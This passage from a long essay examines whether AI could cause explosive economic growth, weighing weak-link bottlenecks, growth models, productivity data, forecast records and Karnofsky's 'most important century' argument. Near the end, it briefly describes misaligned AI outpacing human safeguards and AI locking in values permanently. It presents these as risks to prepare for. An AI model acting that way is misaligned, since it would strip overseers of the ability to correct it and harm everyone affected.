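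That example leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all move to the tenth task, they can do ten units of it, and the limit rises from 10 to 100. The table shows how many times larger output can become when AI does an unlimited amount of some tasks and all the workers move to the rest.

| σ | 75% of tasks automated | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 27 | 72 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 16 | 100 | 400 | no limit |
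| 0.7 | 100 | 2,200 | 22,000 | no limit |

Weak links also delay most of the gains until the end. Suppose AI takes over 2% of all tasks each year and σ is 0.5. Over the first ten years, the automated share rises from zero to 20% and output rises by 56%, or 4.6% a year. Much later, the share rises from 90% to 92% in a single year, and output again rises by 56%. One would therefore expect a long period of moderate growth even if an explosion were coming.

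### How much weak links slow growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed sceptical case in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people doing the same kinds of task. But most productivity growth came from automating more tasks. If businesses had stopped doing so in 1950, 87% of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

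With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of the economy. Even if AI did an unlimited amount of all the work people do at computers, about a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18%. That assumes the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, still far from an explosion.

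Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at their past pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite in about 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks, such as caring for a confused patient at night. If they must, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

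These dates depend on some weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in past years. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate. By contrast, Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that automation will come much sooner than even the fast case allows, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

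*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links, so the value of σ matters a great deal. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments, cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. These probably overstate how well one task can replace another, because when machines get cheaper, firms buy more of them partly to take over new tasks. That is a good reason to give the lower rows of the table less weight. But even the top row allows a 27-fold increase at 90% automation, so weak links alone don't rule out explosive growth if automation is fast and nearly complete.

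Research has weak links too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI research could run short of data as well as computing power. Some experiments also take a fixed time. Even a very capable AI could not shorten a drug trial that follows patients for five years, although it could run more trials at once and choose better drugs to test.

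None of this makes an explosion impossible in theory. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the sceptical models with one by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which allows a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* argues that economists overestimate how much slow-improving industries hold back the rest, because companies can multiply AI workers much faster than populations can grow. It still advises only moderate confidence in explosive growth. Jones himself expects growth to accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The disagreement is mostly about how long the last tasks will take to automate, and whether people will always have to do some of them.

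### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed ways to look for early signs of a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year, not as a date at which output becomes infinite. He argued that the economy can't run on information alone, because people also need food, buildings and energy. Rapid progress in computing leads to explosive growth only if information can readily replace other inputs in production (an elasticity of substitution above 1). In his simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

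Nordhaus looked first at consumer spending. If it shifted towards products that were getting cheaper quickly, such as electronics, total consumption would grow faster. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, it had shifted slightly the other way, slowing growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to production, using data up to about 2015. He published the final version of the study in 2021, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) has since updated three of the tests.

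| Sign of an approaching explosion | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | unclear | dropped, too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | no | neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes | strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | no | dropped, could go either way |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | yes | mild to strong evidence |
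| Official figures miss a productivity boom | no | dropped for now, too little data |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate when growth might pass 20%. In his simulation, growth passed that rate when capital received about 80% of income, a share the United States would reach in about 2100 at the recent pace. The trend in information technology gave a date more than a century away. He called such projections primitive, and they can't predict an early explosion that starts with a sudden change of pace.

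The Stanford researchers added other indicators, including interest rates and energy use, bringing the total to twelve. Six are neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence, but the researchers see "no decisive evidence" overall.

The two strong results, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, are less impressive than they sound, because Stanford compares recent data with what would be expected if each indicator had stopped trending in 2010. An old upward trend that continues can therefore count as strong evidence, and both trends are older than modern AI.

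Negative results aren't conclusive either. In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, growth accelerates while capital's share of income stays at about 37%. In their slower case, an economy that will eventually explode looks the same for 75 years as one that won't. The tests are better at detecting rapid growth that has already begun than at predicting it.

### Nine objections and their probabilities

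Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and estimated the chance that each would prevent world output from growing by 30% or more in a year. For these estimates, they assumed that AI can do most or all of the work people do.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains are too large for every country to give up |
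| Land, energy or equipment runs short | 10–33% | Current use is far below the limits |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | It would have to affect about a quarter of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Statistical agencies would adapt |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | Extra AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
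| People want human services | 1–10% | This affects too few tasks |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them replaced labour in general |
| The laws of physics set limits | 1–10% | The economy is still far from them |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if such AI arrives, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, which they define as a 33% to 66% chance. If each of the first five objections independently had a 20% chance of being right, the chance that all five were wrong would be only about one in three. They argue that the objections are not independent. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once. That justifies putting the chance above one in three, but they don't calculate how far above.

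One of their arguments for explosive growth doesn't need any new ideas. They put the cost of building an AI worker at about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a central estimate of the brain's computing power. At that price, an economy that invests 20% of its output can add workers and equipment fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, which is also plausible, the result fails at 2023 prices. They also assume software as efficient as the brain and leave out the cost of robots. All the world's computers at the time could have run at most about 100 million such workers, so this growth would first require many more chips.

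Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more convincing objections, particularly if general-purpose robots prove hard to build. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12% a year. They think automation would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest plausible pace, and the same increase over 35 years would average 30% a year, just enough to count as explosive. But the increase might be much smaller. With σ at 0.3 and 95% of tasks automated, output could rise at most 72-fold (see the table of weak links), an average of 13% a year over 35 years. Growth could still exceed 30% in the last few years if automation continued at a steady pace.

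On regulation, they point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers took machines, plans and workers abroad anyway. They expect controls on AI to be about as leaky as controls on nuclear weapons, because any country that opts out could gain wealth and military power. As AI gets cheaper to train, enforcement would also require more surveillance.

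This is a good argument against a worldwide ban on developing AI, but a weaker one against ordinary rules on its use. A country could allow AI research and still require a human doctor, judge or building inspector. If output depends heavily on its weakest links, a few such rules could hold back a large part of the economy. Competition between countries might eventually weaken these rules, but a delay of even a few decades could spread out the gains enough to prevent explosive growth.

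The demand for human services works in a similar way. People still pay to watch human chess champions, although computers play better, and many may prefer a human therapist or teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to 5% to 10% of tasks. Output could still rise more than a thousandfold with σ at 0.7, and 27- to 72-fold with σ at 0.3. Such preferences would allow years of explosive growth, but growth could not accelerate forever.

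### Limits on the level of output and on its speed

Output can't grow without limit on a finite planet, but it could still grow explosively before reaching the limit, as it did in Roodman's simulation of an economy that used up its resources.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use. If energy use had to grow in step with output, growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in 26 years, and 3% a year would reach it in 234. People have built on about 1.5% of the habitable land, which allows roughly a 67-fold expansion, or 16 years of growth at 30%. Efficiency gains would allow more growth. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for one computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s, though there is much less room for savings in melting steel or heating homes.

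These figures show that limits on energy and land wouldn't prevent explosive growth from starting. Those limits might end it within a few decades, when the economy would be tens or hundreds of times its present size.

A shortage can slow growth long before anything runs out. If companies double their machines and AI workers but not their land, output less than doubles. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth can still accelerate if doubling every input that investment can expand raises output by at least 60%. They think today's economy easily passes this test. But if tasks or inputs are hard to replace, land and energy would take a growing share of costs as they became scarce, and each doubling of the other inputs would add less output.

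The speed of construction is a more immediate problem. For output to grow by 30% a year without large efficiency gains, power stations, mines and factories would have to expand almost as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so explosive growth would need only twice China's best rate. But China could copy richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do. AI and robots might build much faster than people do, but this hasn't yet happened in any large economy.

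History offers little guidance. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and Erdil and Besiroglu count one new bottleneck since then, when population stopped keeping up with output. From that single case they calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower the estimate to between 10% and 33% because they can't identify an input scarce enough to become one.

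### What AI has done to output so far

Spending on AI has had a modest effect on the American economy. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. That equipment counts towards the output of the countries that make it, so the effect on world output should be larger. Furman also warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve model behind the estimate tends to give small responses.

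The 0.3% measures spending on AI, not what AI can produce, so it isn't much of a test of weak links. Productivity is more relevant, but the evidence on it is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US output per hour rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that excludes gains from using existing workers and equipment more intensively. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on productivity is still small and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

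冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") that Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. If nearly all of that came after 2022, the gain is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted less than 0.1 points a year over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted 0.7. Furman's estimate is closer to Acemoglu's, but AI adoption is still at an early stage.

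Software provides the clearest example of weak links. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted AI tools. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work with the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. The number of new apps rose moderately, and total use of apps didn't rise.

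Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Given a 180% increase in coding and a 30% increase in releases, a simple version of the weak-link formula with that elasticity implies that releases could rise by only about 33% in total, however fast coding became. Further gains would have to come from the other steps, such as deciding what to build, checking it and finding users. AI is starting to do some of these, so the limit isn't permanent.

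AI's ability to finish whole projects has improved much faster than the productivity figures. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. Because agents must complete entire projects, the index includes many of the weak links that tests of single tasks leave out.

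This is the strongest recent evidence against the view that bottlenecks will take many decades to remove. But the projects cover only work that people can do remotely. An agent that fails on more than half of them needs someone to check its work, which takes time and can become another bottleneck. And a model released in November 2026 could hardly have affected the productivity figures for 2025.

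### What each side expects to see, and when

| Forecast | Growth | When |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | US labour productivity grows by about 2.5% a year | the coming years |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve at their past pace | US growth reaches 2.5% a year | 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve as fast as computers | US growth passes 6%, then approaches 10% | 2030, then 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% a year | by 2040 |
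| Erdil and Besiroglu | roughly even chance of 30% a year worldwide, if AI can do most or all work | by 2100 |

The next few years of GDP figures will test some of these forecasts better than others. If American growth is still near 2% or 3% in 2030, Jones and Tonetti's fast case will be wrong, at least on timing, and 30% growth by 2040 will look much less likely. Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast will hardly be affected, because it covers the rest of the century and depends on AI that doesn't exist yet.

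Growth in a single industry could show earlier whether weak links are the main obstacle. If they are, output should jump when AI takes over the last human steps in an industry, even while the rest of the economy grows normally. In software, releases and use would then start to rise as quickly as the amount of code. If releases and use still lagged after AI could do every step, the likely limit would be demand for software.

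## What the growth record is used to argue about the future

If AI did cause explosive growth, much more than incomes would change. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Roodman and Davidson did their studies. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, he argues that this century could matter more for humanity's future than any other. His argument has seven steps:

1. Growth has sped up over thousands of years and is now close to the fastest it has ever been.
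2. Growth at today's rate can't last another ten thousand years.
3. Our era is therefore unusual, and growth will eventually stagnate, explode or collapse.
4. Growth used to accelerate because of the idea feedback loop, which broke when extra resources stopped producing extra people.
5. AI that could do all the work of scientific and technological research would restore the loop.
6. People will probably develop such AI this century.
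7. The resulting change could shape civilisation for billions of years.

History provides evidence about the past acceleration and its cause, but predicting that such AI will arrive this century and that its effects will last requires other evidence.

### Why present growth can't last

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, adapts a calculation from Hanson's blog. If world output grows by 2% a year, about the recent rate in rich countries, it doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years, or 234 doublings, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. A high estimate of our galaxy's mass is 9 × 10⁴² kilograms. If all of that were hydrogen, the lightest element, the galaxy would contain 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. The economy would have to produce about six times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

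Even a billion times as many atoms would delay this point by only about 1,050 years. Slower growth would delay it longer, but at 1% a year the economy would still reach the same size in 16,300 years. Expanding into space doesn't solve the problem either, because the volume that ships can reach at the speed of light grows only with the cube of time. Its annual growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years since departure, which falls below 2% after 150 years.

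Some readers objected that an economy can create more value without using more matter, for example by inventing better experiences. Karnofsky replies in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with an extreme case. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as a year of today's world output, and every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would exceed even that total after about 9,150 years. (His calculation uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only about 116 years earlier.) He concedes that this doesn't prove continued growth impossible, but anyone who expects it to continue needs a better reason than a trend only two centuries old.

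The calculation is strong evidence that growth at today's rate is temporary, but weak evidence about the next hundred years. If growth had to end sometime in the next 82 centuries and we knew nothing else, the chance that it would end in this one would be about 1 in 82. Growth could also fade so slowly that no single century marked its end.

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers readers who would rather wait a few thousand years to hear about the problem. He expects far more people to live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, so he looks for anything today that might affect them. He also thinks people mistake the past few generations for the normal state of the world. These are reasons to take an interest in the distant future, but they don't make a change this century more likely.

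### How unusual the present is

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the same is true of anything that has more than doubled in two centuries, which takes growth of only 0.35% a year. If an economy had always grown by 1% a year, people could have said this about it in every century.

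The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar comparison at the start of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines more capable than people. In 5000 BCE, the economy took about two centuries to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. Now it grows by that amount every ninety minutes, more than a million times as fast. But the amount an economy adds each year is its growth rate multiplied by its size. Since 5000 BCE, the world economy has become about 37,000 times larger, while its growth rate has risen only about 33-fold. Most of the contrast therefore comes from the increase in size, which steady exponential growth would also have produced.

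A 33-fold rise in the growth rate is still a large change. Bostrom then discusses Hanson's growth modes and the possibility of an economy that doubles every two weeks, but says his case for a machine intelligence revolution doesn't depend on extrapolating economic growth. His main argument is about AI that can improve itself. The history of growth makes a drastic change easier to take seriously, but a reader could reject Hanson's extrapolation and still accept the rest of the book.

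### Growth history as a starting probability

A common objection to forecasts of transformative AI is that the world doesn't change that fast. Growth has been a few per cent a year for as long as anyone can remember, so a prediction of 30% annual growth needs very strong evidence. Karnofsky finds this reasonable, and it makes him sceptical of forecasts for the next few years. But he replies that growth has been steady only recently and has mostly accelerated over the whole of history, so he thinks we shouldn't start by assuming that a further acceleration is very unlikely.

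The disagreement is about the prior, the probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended taking an "outside view", which starts from what happened in similar cases. Roodman offers his model as an outside view to set against the conventional forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as poorer countries finish catching up. That forecast is based on American income per person, which has grown by 1.7% a year since 1820, and on population growth, which falls to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection.

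An outside view depends on which cases count as similar, and the growth record allows very different choices. Suppose that farming and industry were the only two great accelerations since 10,000 BCE. If an acceleration is equally likely in every century, two in 120 centuries imply a chance of less than 2% that another will come in the next century. If it is equally likely in every doubling of output, the chance is about 40% for a century of 3% annual growth, because output has doubled about 15.5 times so far and would double another 4.3 times in that century.

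The data don't show whether to count centuries or doublings. The best reason to count doublings is Kremer's feedback loop, so someone who thinks the demographic transition broke that loop has little reason to count them.

Karnofsky also cites an Open Philanthropy study that bases its probabilities only on how long people have been trying to build AI and how much effort they have put in, not on economic growth. Its best guesses for the probability of human-level AI are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. His own 2021 estimates for AI that could automate research are more than 10%, about 50% and about two thirds by the same years. Most of the difference between the two sets of estimates after 2036 therefore comes from evidence about AI itself. He uses Roodman's projection only to argue against an excessive burden of proof, and quotes Roodman's advice to read it loosely, as "merely adding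 plausibility to an upswing in the next century".

### What a little weight on the hyperbola does

Roodman argues that someone who mostly believes the conventional forecast should still give the hyperbola some weight, and that even a little weight changes the forecast a great deal. The added weight gives the forecast a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes become much more likely than under the conventional forecast alone.

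A forecaster might give 95% weight to growth of 2.5% a year, which would make output in 2100 about six times today's, and 5% to a hyperbola that reaches infinity before then. Including the hyperbola would barely change the median forecast for 2100, but it would make the average infinite, even if its weight were only one in a billion.

This last result is a warning sign, because real output will be finite. If output can't exceed 100 times today's level, the average in the example is about 11 times today's output. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's level, the average is about 56 times today's output. The average therefore depends on the ceiling and the weight, and the growth record doesn't establish either one.

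A more modest version of the argument is still defensible. If the hyperbola has a 5% chance of being right, there is roughly a 5% chance of explosive growth, and a government might reasonably prepare for that. But that probability has to change with the evidence. If the growth since 2019 was five times as likely under the conventional model as under the hyperbola, the probability should fall from 5% to about 1%.

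### The population curve has already failed

Another objection is that a hyperbola fitted population growth for a long time and then stopped fitting. Roodman says this failure should make forecasters humble. He also points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, so the present one might too.

The failure of the population curve is more damaging than a single wrong forecast. Before 1800, output and population rose almost together, so the good fits of the two curves are largely the same evidence. Growth in both has since fallen below what the curves predict.

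The hyperbola describes an economy in which extra output produces extra innovators. That link has failed, and the curve can't be used to predict when somebody will build AI that restores it. A median date of 2047 assumes that the link is working now, so using the date as evidence that AI will soon restore it would be circular.

### If history moved in steps

In his note on Cold Takes, Karnofsky says that if better data showed that history consisted of separate growth modes, he would have to give up Roodman's projection of infinite output this century. He says most of his other conclusions would still look about right, but with weaker support.

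He would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's. Hanson considered a "slow" next mode in which output doubles only every two years. Even if this mode lasted twenty doublings, longer than any earlier mode, it would be over in forty years, with output a million times larger. Both projections therefore put an economic transformation within the next century or so, but Hanson's depends on the extra assumption that growth modes follow a pattern.

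The table compares how Karnofsky's main claims fare under three readings of the past.

| Claim | One hyperbola | Separate steps | Acceleration ended in the 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth this century would continue the trend | supported | only if the steps follow a pattern | not supported |
| Two centuries of steady growth don't rule out a change | supported | supported | supported if something replaces population growth |
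| AI that automates research would accelerate growth | theory, with support from history | theory, with less support from history | theory, with support from before the transition |
| Today's growth can't last 10,000 years | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
| Such AI will probably arrive this century | depends on evidence about AI | depends on evidence about AI | depends on evidence about AI |

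Karnofsky's argument therefore depends much less on whether past growth followed a curve or a series of steps than on whether AI can replace human researchers, and whether bottlenecks in the rest of the economy would then stop limiting growth.

### Doubts about a uniquely important century

Explosive growth this century wouldn't by itself make the century the most important one. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, measures a period's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or time directly rather than investing it. This comparison matters in practice because money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so people who care about the distant future might do better to invest it unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

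MacAskill thinks this century may well be unusually influential but probably isn't the most influential of all. One of his arguments is that if a trillion trillion people will live in the future, the chance that any one of us is among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion, before considering any specific evidence. His other argument is that influence has increased with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 couldn't have known how long the future might be or how to improve it, and people in later centuries will probably know much more than we do.

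In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Mogensen (2022) criticises both arguments. Many people think our time is critical because humanity might soon die out, so they can't take a huge future population for granted. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people in his example are the last. If they are, one in 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people still to come. The overall chance is therefore at least 10% of 1 in 7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. Mogensen also objects to the argument from knowledge, saying that MacAskill mainly compares the present with the past and says little to show that influence was rising before.

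Mogensen's reply removes the most extreme obstacle, but 1 in 77,000 is still a very small starting probability. Karnofsky starts with a higher one by supposing a 10% chance that humanity will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next hundred centuries, which gives each century a chance of about 1 in 1,000. He acknowledges that this is far below his own estimate of 15% to 30% that the current century is the most important, in one sense or another.

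The limit on growth could close only part of the gap. Even if the decisive change had to happen while today's growth lasted, each of the next 82 centuries would have only about a 1.2% chance of containing it. The rest has to come from evidence about AI. Karnofsky gets about 17% by multiplying three judgements, none of which comes from the growth record: a two-thirds chance of AI that automates research by 2100, at least a one-half chance that people then stop being the main force in events, and at least a one-half chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable civilisation lasting billions of years.

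### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts made by extending growth curves have usually predicted faster growth than occurred. Von Foerster's population curve reaches infinity in November 2026, and the hyperbolas that Hanson and Korotayev's group fitted to output reach it in 2004 and 2005. Since 2019, output has grown only about a third as much as it would have on Roodman's hyperbola.

Forecasters have usually underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months generally took six to 18.

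| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
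| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests, but his forecasts still fell far short of the results. He says this was partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. The dispute over long-run growth is similar but larger in scale, since forecasters there also have to decide whether the latest change in pace is temporary.

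Eighteen months is a short test, and Todd chose which forecasts to score, including his own. Forecasters have also been too optimistic, as AI researchers were between about 1956 and 1973, according to a history that Karnofsky cites. Still, the recent underestimates are large enough to weaken the objection that predictions of rapid AI progress are just hype.

They are weaker evidence about economic growth. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Progress in AI has therefore made the argument's prediction about technology more likely without yet testing its prediction about growth. The most relevant evidence would be the track record of people who predicted how much a given advance in AI would raise output, but those forecasts have had little time to succeed or fail.

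### Why speed matters, and what growth leaves out

A fast transition would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. If a government takes four years to pass a law, the economy grows 13% in that time at an annual rate of 3%. At 30% it nearly triples, and the industry the law was meant to regulate may have changed completely. Karnofsky expects that in a real explosion, events would move faster than people could process them.

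The risk is greater if the AI systems driving the change are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals incompatible with people's. If such systems did most research, they could gain abilities faster than people could test them or build safeguards. MacAskill describes a related worry, which he associates with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Whoever controls the first greater-than-human AI, or the AI itself, might be able to fix their values in place indefinitely, which could make a mistake during the transition permanent.

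This is a reason to prepare safety tests, laws and international agreements before a transition begins, even if it seems unlikely. Waiting for GDP to accelerate would be risky, because AI could become very capable at research before the rest of the economy grew any faster. But Karnofsky thinks many possible measures could make things better or worse, so he suggests taking clearly useful steps and getting ready to do more, rather than rushing into action.

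The growth record can't show whether a transformed future would be good. Karnofsky thinks it could be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between, and in the introduction to his series, *The Most Important Century*, he writes that it is "very unclear whether this would be a good or bad thing". The charts don't rule out a collapse either. He lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and AI as possible causes, and any of them could cause one without growth slowing first.

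Gross world product measures how much the world produces, not who receives it or how well people live. The spread of farming increased total output while leaving many people shorter and less healthy. Output could also rise sharply in an economy where AI systems did nearly all the work and their owners kept nearly all the income. The definition of output might change too. Roodman suggests that if AI is keeping the accounts in a century, it may count the welfare of artificial minds.
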